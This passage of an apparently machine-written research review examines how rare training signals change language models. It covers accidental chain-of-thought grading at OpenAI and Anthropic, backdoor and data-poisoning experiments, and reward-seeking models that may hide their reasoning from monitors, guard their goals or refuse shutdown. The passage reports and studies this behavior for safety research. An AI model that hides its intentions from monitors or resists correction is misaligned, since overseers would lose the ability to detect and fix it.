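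When 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in the data showed a switch from the key to the hammer after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch. These runs reduced the small probability that the model had originally given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. At higher frequencies, most runs learned to switch for either all kinds of lock or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of lock and 53 learned to for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

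Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, calculated before reinforcement learning began, predicted which runs would succeed. One run in ten learned the switch when this number was about 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80. The total number of attempts was a poorer guide, because a second winner in the same group adds little. With that total held constant, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

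The count also mattered more than rarity. No run had learned one switch with the original budget, but 15 of 20 runs learned it when the researchers made the budget four or eight times larger. The formula had predicted 15.1. These runs therefore resemble the toy model's column without a pull. Splitting the same budget into eight fresh starts cut successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10, which also suggests that small early gains accumulate.

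Two things limit the comparison with a rare penalty. First, each rewarded success makes the next one more likely, whereas a penalty leaves fewer attempts to penalize as it takes effect. Second, the figure of 35 is specific to this artificial environment. Lower learning rates doubled or tripled it, though models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters needed similar numbers.

Reinforcement learning may be unable to teach behavior that a model never shows, however long training lasts. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports on training pretrained models on physics problems in which a familiar formula no longer applies. Reinforcement learning rarely taught a model to solve the kinds of problem that its base model never solved. Continuing one run of Qwen3-8B for 200 more steps on eight kinds of problem it had not learned, with each problem sampled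 about ten times as often, did not extend what it could learn. Behavior that starts out very rare may still be learned, however. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a theoretical post, reasoning aimed at reward can start out very improbable and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in starting probability can be offset by multiplying task diversity by a roughly constant factor.

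### Graders that saw the reasoning

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed an accident that provided a natural experiment on small amounts of unintended reward. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers want to read this text for signs of bad intentions, so they try not to reward or penalize it. A model that gets less reward whenever it admits to a bad plan may learn to stop admitting it. Researchers use the term monitorability for how useful the reasoning is for detecting bad intentions.

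According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, applied it to past runs, and found that some graders had been able to see the reasoning of the models they scored. These graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores fed into the reward. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. The graders had not been asked to judge the reasoning, so it affected the reward only to the extent that seeing it changed their scores. A grader might have marked down an answer because the reasoning sounded unsure or mentioned a shortcut.

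OpenAI looked for effects in three ways:

- It compared scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference.
- It followed a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training and again saw no effect. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
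- It ran experiments that deliberately exposed reasoning to graders. Various amounts of training failed to change properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research, which saw a draft and received answers to its main questions, mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accident alone would have raised about deploying the models.

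### Redwood's objections

The remaining 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests. The comparison of graders has limited precision because graders that couldn't see the reasoning disagreed somewhat with one another when their prompts differed slightly. The grader that could see it disagreed with them about as much. If the ordinary disagreement is 3%, which Redwood Research considers plausible, the comparison could miss a grader whose score changes because of the reasoning in 1% of cases.

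The monitorability score has a different weakness. Redwood's reviewer describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the model's score only in those episodes. During training, the model stops mentioning the goals, but the rest of its reasoning doesn't change, so the monitorability score doesn't either. The review puts the share of penalized episodes at 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. The corrected figure is almost exactly the frequency of the rare reward conflict in the toy model. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer thought it plausible that the staff had already read enough transcripts to notice such mentions.

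The reviewer gave a probability of about 3%, with a question mark, that the accident had made the models suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying thoughts. Even if it had, an attempt at a damaging action would probably still show up in a model's reasoning, because the model would need to think it through. The bigger problem would be losing evidence about the model's goals. Later models trained partly on its outputs could also learn not to mention such thoughts.

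The main gap in the argument is the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps private for commercial reasons. The reviewer guessed that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If the affected graders scored 1.5% of these, and the reasoning changed their scores in 1% of cases, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have carried an unintended signal. Even a small fraction of such a run could exceed all the training in most published studies of how quickly monitorability declines.

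For this comparison, the reviewer assumes that if the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation in reward as everything else combined, *N* episodes change the reasoning about as much as *N*/10,000 episodes in which it accounts for all the variation. The reviewer expects this scaling, which matches the toy model without a pull, from plain gradient steps at a small learning rate, and knows of no strong evidence against it. The results of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues support the idea that pushes accumulate, but their runs succeeded or failed as a whole, so a proportional estimate could be badly wrong near a threshold.

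OpenAI's own dose experiments are the best response to the objection about scale, because they exposed more samples than the accident did. But not every affected sample carries information about a given trait. Confidence varies in almost every group of attempts, so a grader that penalizes hesitation can act on it in nearly all of them. At a rate of 0.1%, a mention of a misaligned goal would occur in about 1 in 63 groups of 16 attempts. The same number of graded episodes is therefore a much smaller dose for the rare trait. This makes the accident less dangerous for that trait, but it also means that experiments on common traits provide little evidence about it. The reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rarer properties.

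### Anthropic's incidents

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic made the same kind of mistake more than once. A technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and it went unnoticed long enough to affect Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4 was also affected, apparently because Anthropic had no settled policy at the time on whether to avoid training on reasoning.

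The post reports no measured effects for these cases. It argues that the 8% incident significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning reflects its intentions, and that even the smallest incident could plausibly have changed behavior because it came so late in training. The pretraining and fine-tuning experiments give mixed evidence on whether late examples have more influence.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training has in effect discouraged them from doing so. He doubts that the accidental rewards are the main cause. The models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their answers, so rewards for the answers probably shape both. If so, a comparison between companies can't isolate the effect of the accidental rewards in 8% of reinforcement learning.

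That comparison has another weakness. The same post praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its graders away from the reasoning, because its models openly described their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that a small amount of the reasoning had been graded by accident. Its models had remained open despite this, so a model's openness doesn't show that no grader ever saw its reasoning.

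A reader's comment below the post quotes a statement that the error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. If that is right, the model may have learned something that shows up only on those tasks, as Clarke and colleagues' models learned to answer in German only for Michael. A measurement across all tasks could miss this. One could check by comparing the model's reasoning on the affected tasks with its reasoning on ordinary coding tasks, though these tasks also differ in other ways.

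Redwood also estimates that reading the exact input to the grader in 100 random episodes would almost certainly have caught the 8% error, since the chance of drawing none of the affected episodes is about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the 0.01% error about 99 times in 100. To find errors that rare, developers could alter the reasoning in many episodes, keep everything else the same, and test whether the reward changes.

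### What a null result can exclude

Turning a share into a count requires the size of the run, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published. The table therefore applies the shares to a run the size of DeepSeek's, about 5.3 million episodes. The real counts may well be much higher.

| Case | Share of episodes | Episodes in a run of DeepSeek's size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | About 426,000 |
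| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | About 80,000 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Fewer than 530 |
| Redwood's hypothetical penalty | 0.0015% | About 80 |

Tens of thousands of graded episodes or more had no visible effect on the monitorability of GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is good evidence that the grades depended little on the model's reasoning, or that the trait they depended on varied too little to matter. But OpenAI found no sign that the reward depended on the reasoning at all, so the result is weak evidence about how models respond to a rare reward that depends strongly on a trait, and it can't show that rare signals are harmless.

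The hypothetical penalty is closer to a real test, and 80 episodes is not obviously too few. Sanchez-Corcuera's small models adopted a new habit after fewer than 80 successful groups, and a similar number of poisoned examples planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a rate of 0.1%, a penalized attempt would nearly always be the only one in its group. Under a scheme like DeepSeek's, it would weigh heavily in the update if the other attempts earned rewards similar to one another.

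Rewards in the unaffected episodes could still outweigh the unintended ones. Suppose that mentioning a misaligned goal reduces an attempt's reward from 1 to 0 in the 1.5% of episodes with an affected grader, and doesn't change the grading elsewhere. This lowers the average reward for a mention by 0.015. If attempts that mention such a goal succeed 1.6 percentage points more often in the other 98.5% of episodes, training favors the mentions overall. If they succeed less often there, training would suppress them even without the affected grader. The selection term in the Price equation adds up all these influences, intended or not, and a small share of unusual rewards can easily be the minor part of the sum. The calculation assumes that the model learns one tendency for all its tasks. It wouldn't apply if the model learned to stop mentioning such goals only in episodes with the affected grader,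 as Hacker Opus learned to misbehave on tasks that looked graded.

A small share of training can have broad effects when developers choose its reward for that purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small share of realistic conversations into its usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests for problems such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health, and training without any health or science data improved results on health. The article doesn't give the exact share or the size of the improvements, and the tests probably overlap in what they measure, so 44 of 53 is weaker evidence than it looks.

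Even so, the amount of training data cannot explain why the deliberate experiment had a broad effect and the accident had no visible one, since both signals took up a small part of the training. In the deliberate experiment, the graders were looking for the traits, the scenarios gave the model reasons to vary in them, and many different situations rewarded the same tendency. The graders in the accident were looking for something else.

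## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. It assumes one pass over the corpus for pretraining, and "unreported" marks a value that the researchers did not publish or did not measure.

| Case | Distinct examples | Exposures | Share | Competing data | Size of effect | Breadth | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New passage, Huang and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.004% | Ordinary text | About 12 tokens recited | That passage | Peak within 100 steps |
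| Book passage, Wei and colleagues | 1 | 16 | Unreported | Ordinary text | Detectable 81% of the time | That passage | Lost in a small model if seen only early |
| Gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Ordinary text | Worked at every model size | Prompts with the trigger | Unreported |
| Compliance backdoor, Souly and colleagues | 50 | 50 | 0.05% to 5% | Ordinary questions, 50 refusals | About 85% success | Harmful requests with the trigger | Near zero after 100,000 clean examples |
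| Command backdoor, Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.0005% | Ordinary text, then post-training | 1.4% of prompts | Prompts with the trigger | Measured after post-training |
| Harmful answers, Qi and colleagues | 10 | 50 | 100% | None | 0.3% to 50.0% | 11 kinds of harmful request | Unreported |
| Restored refusals, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 100% | None | Harmful answers from 95.5% to 0.0% | Many kinds of harmful request | Unreported |
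| One mathematics problem, Wang, Yang and colleagues | 1 | About 2 million | 100% | None | Accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6% | Six mathematics tests | Unreported |
| Insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | 100% | None | Misalignment became detectable | Unrelated questions | Unreported |
| German answers, Clarke and colleagues | 5,000 | 50,000 | 4.8% | Similar lists for other names | 72.0% of answers | Everyday questions that mention Michael | Unreported |
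| Poisonous recipes, Dubiński and colleagues | 1,200 | 1,200 | 20% | Ordinary recipes | 8.7% of answers to one question | Questions with a fishing or sea theme | Unreported |
| New tool in a game, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Unreported | About 35 winning groups | Rises as the habit spreads | Games in which the old tool works | Half of runs adopted it | Usually all nine kinds of lock | Unreported |
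| Accidental grading, Redwood Research | Unreported | Unreported | 1.5% | Other rewards | None detected | None detected | Not applicable |

### Counts, and why they don't transfer

For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples predicts the result much better than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to three of their experiments. The formulas for Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo depend only weakly on the size of the data set. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a data set 100 times larger needs about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The formula for German-switching in pretraining doesn't include the size of the data set at all. Clarke and colleagues found that the same share of marked lists could produce a high rate of German answers in a large training set and none in a small one.

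No single number of examples is enough in every case, though. The number needed depends on the learning rate, the composition of batches, the size of the model, the complexity of the behavior and the choice of examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses training data attribution, which estimates how much each example influences a model's behavior. Training on one selected 5% of a set of bad examples made a model misaligned up to 60% of the time, while training on another 5% gave only 20%. Removing a fifth of the bad examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which fifth it was.

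*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the format of the prompts in three data sets, for example from a request for advice to another style, while keeping the content the same. The format alone could have a large effect on how much misalignment followed.

In the toy model, *N* conflicts that each push by *g* have a total effect proportional to *N·g*. If each example *i* has its own push *g*ᵢ, the total push is the sum of the *g*ᵢ, and the number of examples predicts that total only when the average push is similar in each run. This is true of 250 documents made by one procedure but not of examples from different studies, so we can infer little from 250 gibberish documents about how many examples of another kind a model would need.

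Models changed fastest when the behavior was one they already had, such as refusing harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that training on a single refusal repaired Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in at most ten passes. Repair took no longer when the model had first seen 1,000 harmful examples instead of 10. Adding more refusals improved safety little and noticeably lowered the models' scores on the task they had been fine-tuned for. New behaviors such as the hidden extra command needed far more examples. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the refusal experiments had no other data in the same run.

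### What clean data does

Clarke and colleagues sort earlier findings on clean data into three groups. In some studies it had little effect, as with the 250 documents. In others it weakened the signal, as when Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning nearly disappeared once a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. In a third group, clean data tied the behavior more closely to its trigger. Clarke and colleagues' own experiments add a case in which the behavior hardly appeared until clean data was present.

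Two results from Qi and colleagues show how poorly the number of examples can predict which of these will happen. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, and it gave harmful answers 23.0% of the time. In a second experiment with the same numbers, they added three words to the requests in the harmful examples. The model then gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with those words and 4.2% of requests without them. The extra words gave the model a way to fit both the harmful examples and the refusals, which contradicted each other in the first experiment.

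The benefit of opposing examples also has limits. Ten refusals cut the rate of harmful answers caused by ten examples of the obedient persona from 87.3% to 13.0%. When the harm came from ordinary instruction data, 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 instead lowered it only to 22.1%. Opposing data may therefore work best against a narrow, consistent signal, though the two experiments also differed in length and data set size.

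### Differences that limit comparison

**Text and sampled behavior.** A document can push a model toward text it would hardly ever have written, whereas a reward acts only on the model's own attempts. In Soubki and colleagues' experiments, a trait's early correlation with reward indicated which way the trait would move, but not reliably how far. Training on human preferences is even less direct, because the examples first train a reward model, which then trains the language model. According to Clarke and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not produce a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests. That is roughly 30,000 times the smallest share in the gibberish experiment, although the behaviors and models also differed.

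Researchers usually write poisoned examples to teach one thing, while errors in real data have many causes. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe fine-tuning models on flawed human-written answers and code. These models were only slightly more misaligned than models trained on good human data, and the difference was inconsistent. The toxic persona feature was not very active, and misaligned answers tended to come from models that were also incoherent. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect from the one they saw with synthetic data.

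Examples change a model more when they push its weights in a consistent direction. If 10,000 examples each push the weights one unit in the same direction, the total change is 10,000 units. If their directions are unrelated, the total is typically about 100 units, the square root of the number of examples. Human errors probably fall between these extremes, since careless answers have something in common.

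Small fine-tuning runs often use high learning rates. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary instructions, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened its refusals more. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor experiments, a learning rate 16 times lower required 4.5 times as many poisoned examples. The reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem used a learning rate 50 times lower than Qi's harmful fine-tuning. If the backdoor trend continued that far, a 50-fold reduction would require about 8 times as many examples, while the toy model without a pull gives 50 times as many. Both figures are rough, but a count from a short run at a high learning rate is probably too low for a long run at a low one.

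**Time of measurement.** The persistence column of the table is mostly empty because researchers usually tested models right after the training that changed them. Later training can matter a great deal, as the compliance backdoor shows. An effect can also disappear while the examples that caused it are still in the data. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead of a small added set, the German answers fell to 0% in later passes through the data in most runs.

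### Which regime each case fits

Only some of the experiments varied the data in a way that can distinguish the count regime from the share regime.

| Case | Relevant result | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, German-switching and compliance backdoors | Clean data made almost no difference | Count |
| Harmful answers among mathematics problems | 93.6% with the problems, 95.5% without | Count, but both rates are near the ceiling |
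| Hidden extra command | No steady trend with share, over a fourfold range of clean data | Count, tentatively |
| New tool in a game | A longer run with the same starting mixture succeeded where a shorter one failed | Count |
| Memorized texts in Hubble | Weaker memory in a corpus five times larger | Partly share |
| German answers, 500 marked lists | Peak rate fell when clean lists rose from 25,000 to 200,000 | Share, at that dilution |
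| German answers, 5,000 marked lists | Rate rose as clean lists increased | Neither |
| Harmful examples with added refusals | Effect depended on opposing examples | Neither |
| Poisonous recipes, and mixtures of good and bad advice | Count and share changed together | Cannot be placed |
| Command backdoor in an agent | Count and share changed together | Cannot be placed |
| Ten harmful examples, one refusal, one mathematics problem, insecure code alone | No other data in the run | Cannot be placed |
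| One new passage | Only one exposure, in a short run | Cannot be placed |
| Accidental grading | No effect detected | Cannot be placed |

Whether a case falls in the count regime or the share regime is more closely related to the content of the other data than to the stage of training or the size of the model, as the contrast between backdoors and memorized details shows. The pull *k* in the toy model is therefore better understood as a property of a signal together with the data around it. In a single run, the same model could be in the count regime for one rare signal and in the share regime for another.

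The German experiment fits neither regime for most of its range because the toy model has only one quantity, which other data can reduce or leave unchanged. To describe a conditional rule, the model would need a second quantity for the trigger, as in the regression by Clarke and colleagues. The number of marked examples limits the effect in that regression, so the regression is closer to the count regime than the rise and fall of the German answers suggests.

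### Experiments that found nothing

Researchers have less reason to publish an experiment in which ten examples did nothing than one in which ten examples undid a model's safety training. Suppose a small, odd data set has a 5% chance of producing a striking effect and 20 teams each try one. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 64%, and if the teams publish only their successes, every published attempt will have worked.

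The size of this bias is hard to measure. Domingues and colleagues compiled 49 data sets from research on emergent misalignment and related effects. Of these, 41 had been reported to induce the effect, two were separate controls, and six came from neighboring research. Because the team was looking for data sets that work, the collection doesn't prove that failures went unpublished, and it can't show how often narrow data has no broad effect. For their main tests, they chose the most overt version of each data set and required at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result would be less likely to reflect only a lack of data. Their benchmark therefore provides little evidence about small data sets.

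Selection can also happen within a study. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley's team fine-tuned several models on insecure code and found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. GPT-4o became the standard example. Schreiber and Goldstein later tested 12 open models and found the effect in both runs for only 2 of them. The apparent single-exposure memories that Huang and colleagues explained in other ways also came from a search for striking cases.

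Some null results are published because a study needed them for another purpose. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to explain other models' activations. To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned six models on bad financial, medical or sports advice, mixed equally with ordinary conversations. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, plus or minus 8 points. They reported this in an appendix because it limited the score their method could achieve. They attribute the weak effect to the ordinary conversations, though the experiments on conditional misalignment suggest that questions resembling the bad advice might have revealed more misalignment.

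Studies that test a range of counts, such as those by Souly and colleagues and by Pallakonda and colleagues, are less exposed to this bias because they also report the counts that failed. They are better guides to how many examples a model needs than single demonstrations with ten examples. But they still don't cover a random sample of rare signals, because each team chose a behavior it expected a model to learn.

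## Do the results carry over to rare reward conflicts?

None of the experiments described so far measured a language model's goal horizon before and after reward conflicts. The case that rare conflicts could shorten it therefore rests on five premises, any of which could be wrong. The table shows what supports each one.

| Premise | Direct evidence, from training with rewards | Analogy, from training on text |
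|---|---|---|
| Conflicts occur in useful numbers | None, only forecasts of how developers will train models | None |
| Their effect follows their count | Small models in a text game | Backdoors |
| Rewards change a model much as text does | Small models and very simple learners | None |
| The change shortens the horizon instead of adding an exception | None in favor, some indirect evidence against | Fine-tuning that changes a model's idea of itself |
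| The change survives later training | None | Fading backdoors, realigned models |

The argument looks strongest when the long-term goal is reward itself. The LessWrong post that listed ways for conflicts to arise is about models with this goal. An on-episode reward seeker cares only about the reward for its current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker cares about the reward of a larger self, such as every instance (running copy) of the same weights.

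### How many conflicts would occur

The post predicts that reward conflicts, which current training may lack, will appear once developers train several instances together or keep training models on real work. One example is a technique called confessions, in which developers ask a model that has finished a task to describe honestly what it did, in a separate episode, and reward it for honesty. An on-episode reward seeker that cheated on the task has no reason to hide this. A beyond-episode reward seeker might expect developers to use the confession to close the loophole, which would reduce later instances' reward. But hiding the cheating would lower its score on the confession.

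Even if developers never use confessions to repair their tasks, convincing a model of that could be difficult, so whether an episode contains a conflict depends partly on what the model believes. The same tasks could contain no conflicts early in training, when the model doesn't know about other episodes, and many later, once it understands how developers train it.

Training several instances of a model together is likely to become common because it is useful. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, from the research organization Epoch AI, notes that several agents can try different strategies on a problem whose solution is hard to plan in advance. Together, they can also use more text than fits into one model's working memory. One multi-agent system, Claude Research, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

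If 1% of the 10 million episodes in the toy model's run involved several instances with separate rewards, only one in 1,000 of those 100,000 episodes would have to contain a conflict to produce 100 conflicts. However, the post gives no count for any real run.

The main objection is that training instances together doesn't necessarily make them compete. *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) describes a method in which a main agent hands parts of a task to copies of itself, each with its own context. All of them learn from one reward for the whole task, so an instance loses no reward by helping another. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research argues in a forum comment that such training rewards a model for identifying with its other instances, as does training in which one agent has to stay coherent while repeatedly summarizing its own history. He expects current training to contain substantially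 more of these kinds of training than of training in which instances compete.

The two kinds of training can coexist, though. A single reward for a large project makes it hard to tell which instance deserves credit, so the LessWrong post predicts that developers will grade each subtask separately. Developers can also write conflicts on purpose, as Carlsmith suggested in his gold coins example, so they could make this premise true even if ordinary training doesn't.

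### Whether the effect would follow the count

The backdoor experiments support judging reward conflicts by their number rather than their share of the training data, but only when the rest of the data puts no pressure on the trait that the conflicts affect. Carlsmith argues that ordinary episodes put no direct pressure on beyond-episode goals, which suggests that a model's goal horizon meets this condition.

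But ordinary episodes might not be neutral, because they may penalize reasoning about later episodes, which doesn't improve the result. The LessWrong post calls this speed pressure. If each ordinary episode has one hundred-thousandth as much effect as a conflict, 10 million of them together have as much effect as 100 conflicts.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such pushes accumulate. The researchers, who also tested the two open models trained on reward hacking, took several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary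 loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions than the second. A large difference means the model follows the grader rather than the other authority.

The difference in favor of the grader generally grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the difference stayed near zero. In the toy model, continued growth like this fits a weak pull better than a strong one. However, OpenAI may have changed the mixture of tasks during the run, and the pressure to please graders is unlikely to be rare in reinforcement learning. The study's definition of reward seeking covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect another goal, so the result doesn't show anything about the horizon.

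*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from the same project, hypothesizes that training reinforces putting reward first each time a model perceives a conflict between what its developers intend and what they reward, provided the model is right about what earns reward. If so, the number of conflicts matters, but the list gives no measurements of how much each one contributes.

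### Rewards instead of text

When reward conflicts with a model's long-term goal, reward training can select for one behavior only if the model gives up reward for that goal in some attempts and not in others. Training on a poisoned document doesn't require this variation.

This limits which models rare conflicts could change. The LessWrong post describes beyond-episode reward seekers that don't guard their goals as perhaps "somewhat incoherent, like current models". An inconsistent model will sacrifice reward in some attempts and not in others, so even a few conflicts can affect it. A model that pursues its long-term goal consistently varies less between attempts, so rare conflicts may change it less, even though it is more dangerous.

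There are experiments on horizons and rewards, but with much simpler learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earned more in the current round but less in later rounds. The training algorithm counted only the current round's reward, so every round was a reward conflict. Basic algorithms learned to defect, as intended. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring, sometimes learned to cooperate with its future self.

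These results partly support the premise, since a reward for the current round alone usually produced short-sighted behavior. But with some algorithms the reward did not always produce a short horizon, even when conflicts made up 100% of training. The agents also had no long-term goal at the start, so the experiment tested whether the reward could prevent a long horizon, not whether it could shorten one.

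### Why a small change might be enough

The reason to think conflicts could be potent is that the two kinds of reward seeker have much in common. Both pursue reward, but they differ in whose reward counts. The LessWrong post argues that training may therefore need to change the weights only slightly to turn a beyond-episode reward seeker into an on-episode one. Changing the model's understanding of its self could be enough, and pretraining and character training (fine-tuning that gives a model a consistent personality) may leave that understanding weak.

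Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how easily a model's self-concept changes. They fine-tuned five open models to identify with their weights, the running instance, the model family, their goal or their preferences. Each training set consisted of 1,200 questions and answers about identity, such as what "I" refers to and when that thing ceases to exist. Another model checked the data for preferences, intentions and value judgments. Each run made two passes over the data, for 2,400 exposures in 150 gradient steps.

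They then put the models in situations that did not appear in the training data. In one, an operator proposed to end the thing the model identified with, for example by deleting its weights. In another, the operator proposed to shut the model down and give its work to an identical copy. In a third, the model chose which idea of the self its successor's training data should favor. The table gives averages over the five models.

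| What the model identifies with | Rise in refusals to let that thing end | Calls an identical copy itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Favors its own idea of the self in its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (before training) | Not applicable | Under 1% | 47% | Not applicable |
| Weights | 45 points | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| Running instance | 52 points | 0% | 11% | 69% |
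| Model family | 27 points | 39% | 74% | 88% |
| Goal | 8 points | 80% | 95% | 77% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 83% | 84% | 67% |

When the operator proposed to end something the model did not identify with, refusals fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the models did not become more protective of everything. The training changed what all five models protected. This is good support for the post's claim that a model's idea of its self is malleable.

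Hao and Ho's experiment is weaker evidence that rare reward conflicts can change a model. The identity data made up all of the training, the learning rate was high, and each answer stated the new idea in words. A conflict supplies only a reward, which doesn't distinguish between points lost for identifying with the wrong thing and points lost for wasting time. The models only chose between options in hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version with a single random seed.

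The results also show that a narrow self does not imply a short horizon. The models that identified with the running instance had the narrowest self of the five, yet they chose to pass their own idea of the self on to a successor in 69% of answers. They also refused to let the instance end much more often than before. A conflict that taught a model to identify only with its current instance might therefore still leave it with goals about what happens after the episode.

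### A model with an unrelated long-term goal

The standard example of a model with an arbitrary long-term goal is one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over all time. To turn it into an on-episode reward seeker, training would have to change both what it pursues and its time horizon. If the two kinds of reward seeker are close together in the space of possible weights, this model is probably much further from an on-episode reward seeker.

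The paperclip model would also give up reward less often. According to the LessWrong post, such a model knows that it can't make real progress on its goal during training, so it takes no risks. A beyond-episode reward seeker constantly has reason to give up reward, because covering for another instance in a confession is easy and helps right away. Each conflict has less effect on the paperclip model, because there are fewer sacrifices to penalize and a penalty is less likely to change the goal itself.

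Carlsmith imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and asks whether some tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him a longtermist, someone who gives priority to the distant future. It seems that a small enough adjustment would not. Carlsmith uses this to doubt that training could easily create long-term goals, but the reverse change seems no easier. He doesn't rely much on this intuition, because networks have so many weights that a series of small helpful steps may connect states that seem far apart, just as evolution built eyes through small improvements.

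### Exceptions and goal-guarding

A conflict may change the model without changing its horizon. The LessWrong post says conflicts could push a beyond-episode reward seeker toward on-episode reward seeking or toward goal-guarding. On-episode reward seekers and goal-guarders both take the reward in every conflict, so they behave identically in training.

The model could also learn a simpler exception without planning to protect itself. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes how a model might sort tasks by what their graders check and behave accordingly on each kind. Safety training on one kind of task would then not carry over to the others. The paper adds that if a model pleases its graders only to reach a later goal, training may change its beliefs about oversight but not its values.

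Højmark and colleagues found behavior that depended on such beliefs. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could finish the task only with that tool. The late checkpoint of the o3 run was much more likely to keep its promise if the invented documents said that graders reward honesty than if they said that graders reward finishing the task. The early checkpoint showed only a small difference. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model's honesty depend more on its beliefs about the grader. A model trained on reward conflicts could similarly learn that graders don't reward notes to later instances, and write them whenever it believes nobody is grading.

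Guarding a goal is hard, however, because the model has to understand how training affects it, plan around that, and carry out the plan reliably. The LessWrong post gives three reasons why beyond-episode reward seekers in particular might fail. Some may care about later reward only over a short stretch of calendar time, so they would have no reason to resist a change that takes effect after that. The change may need only a small update, so it could happen before the model learns to guard its goal. And easy opportunities for later reward will tempt the model into mistakes that training can penalize.

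Other considerations make guarding more likely. A reward seeker already pays attention to how developers grade it, so it has much of the knowledge that guarding requires. The goal of pursuing later reward would also have an advantage if the model learned it first. Developers may unintentionally favor guarding too, since they discard models that behave badly in tests and a guarding model tries to pass those tests.

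Guarding might not protect the goal anyway. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the guarding hypothesis, in which the goal stops changing once the model starts to play along, from a looser one, in which it changes less than it otherwise would. He tests the strict version with a thought experiment in which an altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years, after which he will receive billions of dollars to give away. When he stacks better than expected, a machine connected to his brain makes whatever he did more likely, and when he stacks worse, it makes it less likely.

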